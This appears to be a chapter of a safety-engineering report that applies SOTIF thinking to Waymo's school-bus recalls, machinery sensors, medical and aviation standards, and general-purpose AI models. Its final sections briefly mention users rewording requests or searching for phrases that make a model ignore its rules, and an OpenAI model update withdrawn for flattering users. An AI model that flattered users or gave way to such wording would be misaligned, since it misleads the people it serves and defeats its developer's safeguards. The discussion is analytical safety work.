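None of these is likely to reverse the finding. The injury benchmark would have to be almost five times too high before the confidence interval included no advantage. For serious injuries and airbag deployments, Waymo does not correct for unreported human crashes, which makes its cars look worse by comparison. The choice of human drivers to compare against matters more for what can be concluded. In these data, Waymo's cars crash less often than the current mix of drivers, but regulators are starting to ask for the safety of a competent and careful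 driver. Waymo uses a sober driver who is watching the conflict as a reference in its assessments before release, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Waymo argues in its safety case that the cars are safe enough. After release, it uses the crash data comparison to check whether the safety case was right, but does not present the comparison as proof.

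### The school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo gives this account in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

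The system ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped", which SOTIF calls an insufficiency of specification. This insufficiency had no effect until the update to a different component caused the wrong prediction. A test of school-bus behaviour on the July software would therefore have been sound evidence in July, but would have misled anyone who relied on it in September.

Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around a bus near children who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and had installed it in all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. In December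 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The crash table could not have revealed the problem, since nobody had been hit, so someone had to count the dangerous behaviour itself. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, slightly more often than the cars are involved in a crash with an injury. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child (an invented figure), even a hundred passes would probably not add a single injury to the statistics.

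Waymo could also have restricted the service while it looked for the cause. Authorities in Texas asked it to suspend operations in school districts, but the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

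One of these had a different cause from the one in the recall filing. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading pupils, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings. A claim that the repaired software stays stopped for school buses depends on remote assistants answering correctly, and the November fix, which changed how the software ranked priorities, could not protect against a wrong answer.

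Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison is a weak defence, even though it may well favour the company, because a careful driver stops and a fleet running the same software repeats the same mistake wherever the conditions recur.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo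 pour des infractions* (2026). That would be consistent with a second, more effective repair. But a citation requires a camera to record the car or a police officer to see it, so an assessor would also want Waymo's own count of how many school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed.

### Who can demand a safety case

Two sets of United Nations rules will soon make such evidence a legal requirement. Both apply to automated driving at Level 3 and above, while other regulations cover AEB. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do so with an audited safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. After release, they must monitor their vehicles and report significant events.

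A safety case suits these rules because many of their requirements have no fixed test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts a required following distance, which a car either keeps or does not, with general requirements for which regulators supply no metric. For these, the manufacturer has to use numbers to argue that the system complies and show how it responds in relevant scenarios.

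The UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the parallel Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries may adopt or ignore, on 24 June 2026. Neither Gardner nor Inside Global Tech lists conformity with ISO 21448 among the requirements. A manufacturer can use its SOTIF work as evidence in the safety case, but must argue that the work is relevant.

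Regulators have already started work on amendments. In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. It also proposed considering rules for remote assistance, the weak point in the Austin case. Japan wants to examine driving systems trained end to end, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a system crashed.

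In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national system of authorisation and licensing. It requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which was still a draft in 2026. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance, but the first means a company cannot rely on that balance alone. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements, but much of the secondary legislation has yet to be made.

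China told a UN working group in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For the SOTIF work itself, Chinese manufacturers can use GB/T 43267, a voluntary national standard derived from ISO 21448.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft UN template in January, and its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the template's requirements. In July the agency began revising its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and it will take comments until July 2027. For now it can investigate suspected defects, press for recalls and require companies to report crashes, but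 these powers do not let it demand a safety case before release. It opened its school-bus investigation only after a media report of a violation.

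## How machinery, robotics, medicine and aviation handle the same problem

ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles. A warehouse robot that stops for people resembles a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), but its makers follow machinery standards, and makers of medical devices and aircraft have their own. These industries seldom use the term SOTIF, and they distinguish faults from weaknesses differently.

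### What a safety integrity level promises

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. It covers safety functions, each of which puts equipment into a safe state when a particular hazard arises. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it must remove. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

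Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that these rates apply only to random hardware faults. Engineers guard against mistakes in design and software by choosing development measures from tables according to the level, but the standards don't specify how effective the measures have to be.

A sensor can therefore satisfy the hardware limit and still fail to detect a person. Suppose that a robot's sensor never breaks but misses one kneeling worker in 1,000, and that the robot meets a kneeling worker every 100 hours. The sensor will miss one every 100,000 hours on average, which is ten times the rate of dangerous hardware failures that SIL 2 allows.

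IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft standard on protective sensors, states that functional safety standards give too little guidance on sensors that cannot detect the specified object in certain surroundings. It says the result could be an intolerable risk to persons. SOTIF is based on the same reasoning, but IEC keeps the problem within functional safety. In the draft, a fault can result from a deficiency in the specification or design, so a machine builder can treat this limitation as a fault, while a carmaker would call it a functional insufficiency.

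### Sensors that protect people from machines

*AI at work* (2021) describes three layers of machinery standards: basic standards for all machines, standards for groups of safety topics, and standards for particular kinds of machine. For a driverless warehouse truck, the machine-specific standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers whom the truck must detect, while the sensor standards cover how to show that a sensor can detect them.

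The older sensor standard, IEC 61496, covers devices such as light curtains and laser scanners. IEC describes its guidance as clear but limited to typical indoor industrial conditions and parts of adults' bodies. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the specification IEC TS 62998-1, applies where such a product standard lacks the necessary provisions. Manufacturers using it define the classes of object their sensor must detect and the environmental influences it must withstand. In a public place, those objects may include wheelchairs and walking sticks. A companion document from IEC (2023) helps manufacturers choose test objects with the right physical properties for each sensing technology.

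The specification is about to become a full standard. IEC approved the text for registration as a final draft in May 2026 and has scheduled the next step for February 2027. The draft defines detection capability as the ability to detect "within the limits of use as specified by the manufacturer". These limits serve the same purpose as a car's operational design domain (ODD).

The ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, shows how this works for a new technology. It locates objects by the echoes of sound pulses it emits. Sonair's chief executive said the optical tests in IEC 61496 were mostly irrelevant to the sensor, so the company used IEC 62998 to work out acoustic tests (Wessling, 2026, *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*). According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, a cylinder 70 mm across, wrapped in two layers of corduroy, represents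 a lower leg, and a cylinder 155 mm across represents a torso seen from the side. Both sizes correspond to people older than 14. The sensor's safety function covers legs up to 2.5 metres away and torsos up to 3 metres away, with shorter ranges towards the sides.

### A kneeling worker, dust and cold air

Suppose a robot with this sensor drives at 1.2 m/s towards a worker kneeling to pick up screws. In Sonair's example figures, the sensor, controller and robot together take 0.287 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 1.33 metres to brake. With a small margin for speed, the protective zone must be about 1.68 metres long.

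That is long enough if the nearest part of the worker is the torso. But the worker is reaching 60 cm towards the robot, and Sonair has demonstrated detection of legs and torsos but not hands. If the sensor reacts only to the torso, the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when it reaches the hand. The integrator, the company that builds the sensor into the robot, therefore has to lengthen the zone to about 2.28 metres. Sonair leaves allowances for outstretched arms to the machine's risk assessment.

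Posture is easy to overlook. Sonair's summary of the assumptions for driverless trucks lists people standing and lying on the ground. The assumptions also include that everyone is trained and at least 14, and that nobody uses a wheelchair. An integrator who tested only the two listed postures would have what SOTIF calls an insufficiency of specification. Posture also matters for a conventional laser scanner, which covers a single horizontal slice at about leg height and can miss a person leaning in above it.

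Integrators also face the trade-off between late and needless braking. They can prevent some false stops by making the sensor wait until it has detected an object in several consecutive pulses. Four extra pulses lengthen its response from 112 to 334 milliseconds, so the robot travels another 27 cm before the sensor responds.

Dust is easier to deal with on a robot than on a car. When Sonair's sensor detects too much dust on itself, it switches its safety output off, which stops the robot. An AEB system with a blinded camera can only warn the driver and leave the car moving. But Sonair cautions that frequent false stops may lead operators to bypass the sensor. The company also requires users to get its written approval before using the sensor around very fine or electrically conductive dust.

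Temperature can cause an error that the device doesn't detect. The sensor calculates distance from the speed of sound, which is lower in cold air. If the integrator configures it for 20 °C and the hall cools to 0 °C, a person 2 metres away is measured as about 8 cm farther away. Nothing has broken, but the robot may brake too late. Sonair therefore requires integrators to enter the lowest temperature that can occur.

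### What the sensor's certificate covers

The assessment company exida certified the sensor in June 2026. The company's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) gives the sensor a SIL 2 rating and a dangerous failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 6.7 million hours. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or objects "larger than the device's detection capability" in a protective zone. Readers have to look up that capability in the manual.

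The certificate lists IEC 61508, IEC 61496-1 and ISO 13849, the standard for machine control systems. It doesn't list IEC TS 62998, which appears in Sonair's *EU Declaration of Conformity*, a document the company issues under its sole responsibility. Sonair's manual states that exida's assessment also confirmed the detection capability, so integrators don't need to repeat the cylinder tests. They still need to run their own tests if people may wear fur or other sound-absorbing clothing, which can make them harder to detect.

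exida also requires a separate calculation for the complete safety function. Suppose the controller fails dangerously at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the brakes at 9 × 10⁻⁷ (both figures are invented). Together with the sensor, the total is 11.5 × 10⁻⁷, above the SIL 2 limit of 10 × 10⁻⁷, so the robot's stopping function reaches only SIL 1 despite its SIL 2 sensor.

The integrator's calculations need checking even when they follow the manual. In Sonair's example of a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, the zone is 0.53 metres before the allowance for measurement error. The text specifies 80 mm to protect the feet, but the calculation uses 60 mm. The manual's formula for the allowance for the body's curved shape gives about 50 mm, not the printed 22 mm. Correcting both would make the zone about 5 cm longer. Certification of the sensor does not detect such mistakes, which is why Sonair also tells users to test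 every configured zone on the actual machine.

### AI inside a safety function

The ADAR One calculates positions from echoes. A camera with a trained detector could recognise more kinds of people and postures, but it fits poorly with IEC 61508. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI can make behaviour harder to predict and verify.

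The error rates of trained models are also far higher than SIL 2 allows. Adler and Klaes put the error rate on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Sonair's specification assumes that a person or object enters the zone four times an hour. If one entry in a thousand led to a missed person, the robot would miss someone every 250 hours, whereas SIL 2 requires a million hours or more between dangerous failures. Using several images per person would narrow the gap if the misses were independent. Adler and Klaes conclude that a table of measures for each SIL would not work for AI, and recommend an assurance case, of which a safety case is one kind.

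ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, offers a way to sort the cases. It first divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing functional safety methods, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all. It then grades each use by its effect on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a warehouse robot |
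|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety function | A trained detector stops the robot for people |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making such decisions | A model tells technicians that a sensor is wearing out |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system | A model writes control code or suggests tests |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it | A route planner sends the robot through busier aisles |
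| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A model counts pallets |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a model that shows operators how leaking hydrogen may spread. The designers place the model at level D because a conventional shutdown system works independently of it. This classification is sound for the shutdown but less so for the operators, since someone who enters a room because the display shows no hydrogen is relying on the model for safety.

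For AI that existing standards cannot cover, ISO/IEC recommend choosing the properties the system needs, such as robustness, and setting acceptance criteria for collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. The suggested evidence includes a comparison of the training data with the hazard analysis, tests of the complete system in simulation and in the real world, and monitoring in use. Engineers can also add a conventional supervisory system to keep the model's behaviour within safe limits. If a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually departs from what the engineers tested.

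TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will. According to DIN's project entry *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use it alongside the existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing the series. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry. Until the series is complete, a company that wants a trained detector at level A1 has to negotiate much of the evidence with its assessor.

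### Medical devices

Medical device makers use one standard, ISO 14971, for hazards in both normal use and fault conditions. It requires them to identify these hazards and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then reduce the risks, weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keep collecting information after sale. Like ISO 21448, the standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

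Pulse oximeters can be unsafe even when they work as designed. They estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the result. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which appear safe, with blood tests. The tests showed dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In SOTIF terms, the oximeters had a performance insufficiency that skin colour could trigger, rather than a fault.

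A medical device's risk class determines how closely an outsider checks the manufacturer's work. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) lists three main classes in the EU and the United States and four in Japan and Canada. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskiest devices before sale, while in the EU independent organisations called notified bodies do so. Approval is for a stated medical purpose, so evidence that an oximeter works on adults in hospital doesn't show that it works on newborns.

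### Aviation

Aircraft developers look for wrong requirements before certification. Under ARP4754B, the engineering association SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, developers must show that the requirements are correct and complete, a step called validation. They must also justify their assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot will react.

A flawed requirement contributed to an Airbus A320 accident in Warsaw in 1993, even though the software worked as designed. To prevent reverse thrust in flight, the software allowed it only when both main landing gears carried weight. The aircraft touched down on its right wheels in wind and heavy rain, so reverse thrust was unavailable until the left wheels followed about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes but also named the design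 of the braking systems.

This approach is hard to apply to machine learning because developers cannot trace a network's weights to written requirements. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, bans AI at high integrity levels. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for models that assist or work with people and stop learning before approval. In it, the agency asks developers to define an ODD for the model and show that their data cover it. In late 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications, beginning with these less autonomous uses.

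### A stated use and a responsible party

In all these industries, someone has to state what the product is for, and the safety evidence applies only to that use. Stating the intended use made it possible to test the ultrasonic sensor with a few standard objects, without trying it on every robot. An integrator may use the sensor outdoors, but then has to show in each case that it is safe.

Sonair is responsible for what the sensor can detect, and the robot's designer is responsible for the zone the sensor has to cover. This division fails if each company assumes that the other has considered the kneeling worker, so an assessor should look for assumptions that one company has written down and no other company has checked.

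| Standard | What counts as the intended function | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | A driving or assistance function under stated conditions | Hazard analysis, tests, driving data and an argument for release | The manufacturer; authorities where vehicle rules require it |
| IEC 61508 (general) | A safety function that puts equipment into a safe state | Hardware failure rates and development measures for the SIL | An assessor, who must be more independent at higher levels |
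| IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998 (protective sensors) | Detecting stated people or objects within the limits of use | Tests with representative objects and surroundings | The manufacturer, often with a notified body; the integrator for the finished machine |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | A safety function that contains AI, guards an AI system or was developed with AI | Suggested criteria for data, training and outputs, plus system tests | Nobody separately, since it sets no requirements |
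| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | A stated medical use | Risks in normal and fault conditions, weighed against benefits, and data from use | The manufacturer; a regulator or notified body, depending on the risk class |
| ARP4754B (aircraft) | An aircraft function under stated operating conditions | Validated requirements and assumptions, and proof that the system meets them | The developer and an aviation authority such as EASA |

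## What the intended function of a general-purpose AI would be

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, comes without a statement of what it is for, unlike a warehouse sensor or an oximeter. The same model writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions, and its developer did not specify these uses individually. An engineer who applies SOTIF to such a model must first establish what the developer intended.

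### What counts as the purpose in EU law

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation determine what the intended use is. In SOTIF terms, the definition combines the intended function with the operational design domain (ODD). *Article 3* also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

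The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider sells it. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so in this sense nobody can measure the performance of a product with no stated purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

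A provider that leaves its system's purpose open is still subject to the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This resembles an ODD in permissive mode, which includes every condition its author does not explicitly exclude. A broad purpose also means that few uses count as misuse. If a provider offers a chatbot for every office task, a manager who ranks applicants with it is using it as intended.

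Lawyers disagree about who sets the purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, writes that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the provider's intention. But a company that uses an AI system can take over the provider's duties if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. In an example from CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot for filtering job applications, but someone at a company still uses it to screen CVs. The company might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

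The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Translating the terms

The law settles who answers for a use, but an engineer still needs to know what each SOTIF concept would mean for a model.

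| SOTIF term | Counterpart in a general-purpose model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Helping with whatever users ask, within the developer's rules | Poor; no list of tasks to test against |
| ODD | Permitted users, languages, topics and connected tools | Good for a narrow product, poor for an open chatbot |
| Functional insufficiency | A tendency to invent facts or to guess missing ones | Good |
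| Triggering condition | A prompt, document or tool result that brings out the weakness | Good, but nobody can list them all |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A lawyer files a chatbot's citations without checking them | Good |
| Feature abuse | Someone rewords a request until the model explains how to make a weapon | Poor; SOTIF excludes it, but it is central to the risk |

SOTIF's terms fit AI best when a model gives a false answer to an unusual prompt. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs "33", meaning pounds. The child weighs 15 kg, so the right dose at 15 mg per kilogram is about 225 mg. All the computers work correctly, but the model assumes kilograms and answers 495 mg. Its tendency to guess a unit is the functional insufficiency, and the missing unit is the triggering condition. The confident wrong answer is the hazardous behaviour, and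 it leads to harm if the parent does not check the packet.

The same kinds of remedies also apply to a language model. The developer could train the model to ask for the unit, stop it from giving doses or have it refer parents to a pharmacist. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a car cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden from view will do. The hidden pedestrian is the triggering condition, and one remedy is to include such scenes in the training data. A language model's training data could also include questions with missing units.

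Triggering conditions are harder to list for a general-purpose model than for a car. The parent could ask in another language, misspell the drug's name or mention the weight ten messages earlier, and each version might get a different answer. For AI components in cars, Czarnecki and Kuwajima advise grouping the conditions and measuring an error rate in each group. That is more practical here than searching for every trigger.

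### Where the translation strains

A car's operational design domain (ODD) sets limits that the car or its driver can observe, such as rainfall or speed. A chatbot's provider can restrict languages and topics, but whether an answer is safe may depend on facts about the user that are missing from the input. A nurse, a novelist and a person at risk of suicide could all type the same question about the lethal dose of a drug, and no limit on the wording would separate them.

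An AEB system brakes the car itself, and the driver behind may still prevent a collision. A chatbot's text does harm only after somebody acts on it, and in the dosing example the parent is the last safeguard. But a fraudster who asks for a message to persuade an elderly woman to transfer her savings wants the harm and won't correct the output. The victim won't either, because she never sees the chatbot. The chatbot has no performance insufficiency here, because a better-written message does more damage. At most, its specification is insufficient because it doesn't rule out such messages.

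SOTIF excludes deliberate abuse. An assessment of a general-purpose model that did the same would miss some of the worst possible outcomes, such as help with a biological weapon. Attackers also make SOTIF's estimates of exposure unreliable. Suppose an odd phrase makes a model ignore its rules, and ordinary users type it once in ten million conversations. Accidental use adds almost nothing to the risk. But an attacker searches for such phrases, uses one that works reliably and may publish it, so the phrase's past frequency no longer indicates how often it will cause harm. The AI Act's definition of misuse suits general-purpose models better than ISO's, because it does not exclude deliberate acts that a provider could foresee.

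### Judging a model or judging its use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways of assessing AI. Downstream safety means assessing a system in its context of use, as traditional safety engineering does. Upstream safety means assessing what a model can do, largely regardless of where it will be used.

A humanoid robot is one example of why context matters. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important safety measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Testing the robot's strength would give the same result in both places, so it would not show which measure each one needs.

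The upstream frameworks that McDermid and colleagues review, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set thresholds for capabilities such as automating cyberattacks or helping to create biological weapons. The developers test for these capabilities and add safeguards. McDermid and colleagues remark that, in downstream terms, this work focuses on SOTIF. Both deal with products that have not broken, but in SOTIF engineers start from a use and look for ways the function could fall short in it, while these tests often check whether a model performs a dangerous task too well. McDermid and colleagues suggest calling such capabilities "particular risks" rather than hazards. The term comes from aviation and covers events with far-reaching consequences, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

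They also compare capability tests to the analysis of a "safety element out of context", ISO 26262's term for a component that engineers analyse without knowing its final use. They doubt that this works well even for simple components. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or one or two for the rear wheels only. The car may pull to one side if a motor driving a single wheel stops, but it mainly loses power if a motor driving the whole axle stops. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more complex than analysing one actual car.

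The example rests on the researchers' experience, not a measurement, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to a language model. The motor had only a few possible arrangements, all of which turned wheels, while a model's developer can't even list the kinds of product that customers will build.

McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two approaches. Upstream tests could produce a list of "deviation classes", or general ways in which models go wrong. One is distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Downstream engineers would then make each class specific to their system. For a self-driving car, they might ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that could lead to an unsafe path. The researchers call the idea speculative because a deviation has to be from an intended function, which is much easier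 to define for a conventional system with a narrow scope.

### An ODD for AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining the scope of an AI system with an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system should work. Most assessments of AI examine a system's general properties without defining these conditions. Khlaaf argues that this makes evaluating the risk of models that can do many things "intractable", because they have too many applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

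Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- **Application.** The field of use, such as law or human health, from a list of 17.
- **Users and agents.** Everyone involved, including the people whose data trained the model and the people it makes predictions about.
- **Vector.** The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics.** Age, disability, race and others.
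- **Assets.** What the organisation could lose, such as data or money.

The developer or user company carries out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessors go through the categories, record each hazard with its trigger and rate its severity and frequency. One entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The trigger is using it on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

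This follows the logic of SOTIF so closely that the skin-cancer entry would fit into a SOTIF analysis almost unchanged. But the five categories describe who and what a system may affect more than the limits within which it works. A test engineer can design a test from "rain below 2.5 mm per hour", but cannot work out from "human health" which patients or documents to include. A team would have to add such limits itself, as Khlaaf encourages. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, so the "probable" in the example is a judgement.

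*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) proposes an "Agentic Job Description" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The description sets out the limits of an agent's authority, the context it operates in and the criteria for judging its work. For instance, an agent that handles refunds might be allowed to pay up to €100 and have no access to payroll. Software outside the model can enforce both limits, so they resemble a car's maximum speed more closely than topic restrictions do. Park presents the paper's cases as a conceptual proof, so they do not show how well such descriptions work in practice.

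### One model, two products

The following invented example applies these ideas to one model used in two products. A hospital uses the model to draft discharge letters to family doctors, and the developer offers it to the public as a chatbot.

| | Discharge-letter writer | Open chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Draft a letter from the hospital's record | Help with any request the developer's rules allow |
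| ODD | Adults on two wards; typed notes in English; a doctor signs every letter | Almost any topic, language and user; nobody checks the answers |
| Hazards | The letter lists a medicine the patient should no longer take, or omits a new one | Wrong medical advice, faulty code, help with fraud and many others |
| Functional insufficiency | The model cannot reliably tell which of two conflicting notes is current | The model tends to answer without asking for missing facts |
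| Triggering condition | A doctor stops the blood thinner warfarin, but an older list still includes it | A user asks about taking ibuprofen and does not mention taking warfarin |
| Foreseeable misuse | A busy doctor signs without reading | A user relies on the answer instead of seeing a doctor |
| Abuse | An employee adds a drug to a letter in order to obtain it | Someone searches for wording that defeats the safeguards |

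The hospital can enforce much of its ODD with ordinary software. The record contains the patient's age, so the program can refuse to draft a letter for a child. It can also compare every medicine in the draft with the patient's current prescriptions and flag the warfarin. The chatbot cannot make that comparison, because only the user knows about the warfarin, and they asked without knowing that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in people who take it.

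The hospital can also estimate its risk. If it sends 20,000 letters a year and one draft in 500 contains a medicine error, there are 40 errors a year. If doctors read every draft and catch 90% of the errors, four remain. If they sign half the letters unread, all 20 errors in those letters remain, plus two in the others, for a total of 22. The hospital could compare this with the errors in letters that doctors used to write themselves, using the GAMAB principle from the section on acceptable risk. It might decide that the software should ask the doctor to confirm each change of medicine.

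The chatbot's developer would need a similar calculation for each kind of request, and a good result for medicines would not support any claim about code or fraud. Each upstream test of the shared model gives the same result for both products. If the model often misreads conflicting documents in a test, the hospital learns what to check, but not how many wrong letters it will send. McDermid and colleagues would divide oversight similarly. Existing regulators would assess uses in their own fields, while national AI regulators would focus on direct use of general-purpose models and on risks that cross fields.

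### Behaviour specifications as a statement of intent

Developers publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic's document is called Claude's Constitution. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, to having such a specification. It must include the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins).

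*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) examines how detailed model specifications need to be. The Model Spec gives descriptions, examples and exceptions for its principles. The latest Constitution that Chan discusses explains its principles at much greater length than an earlier version, which did not cover how autonomously the model should act. The system prompt of xAI's Grok 4 forbids specific activities, such as cyberattacks, but gives no examples.

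Vague wording can hide a safety decision. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons leaves open whether the model may explain in general terms how such weapons work. Principles can also conflict, as when honesty would require revealing dangerous information. Chan counts more than 30 principles in the Model Spec and more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs. Thirty principles form 435 pairs, so Chan may have counted each pair twice, which would give 870. Chan thinks it is enough to settle the conflicts that could significantly affect the most serious risks. The Model Spec handles many conflicts through a chain of command that ranks the sources of instructions.

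These documents can partly serve as a specification. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after observing that it flattered users, contrary to the intended behaviour. Without a stated intention, the company would have found it harder to call this a deviation. A SOTIF engineer could also treat a missing or ambiguous principle in these documents as an insufficiency of specification.

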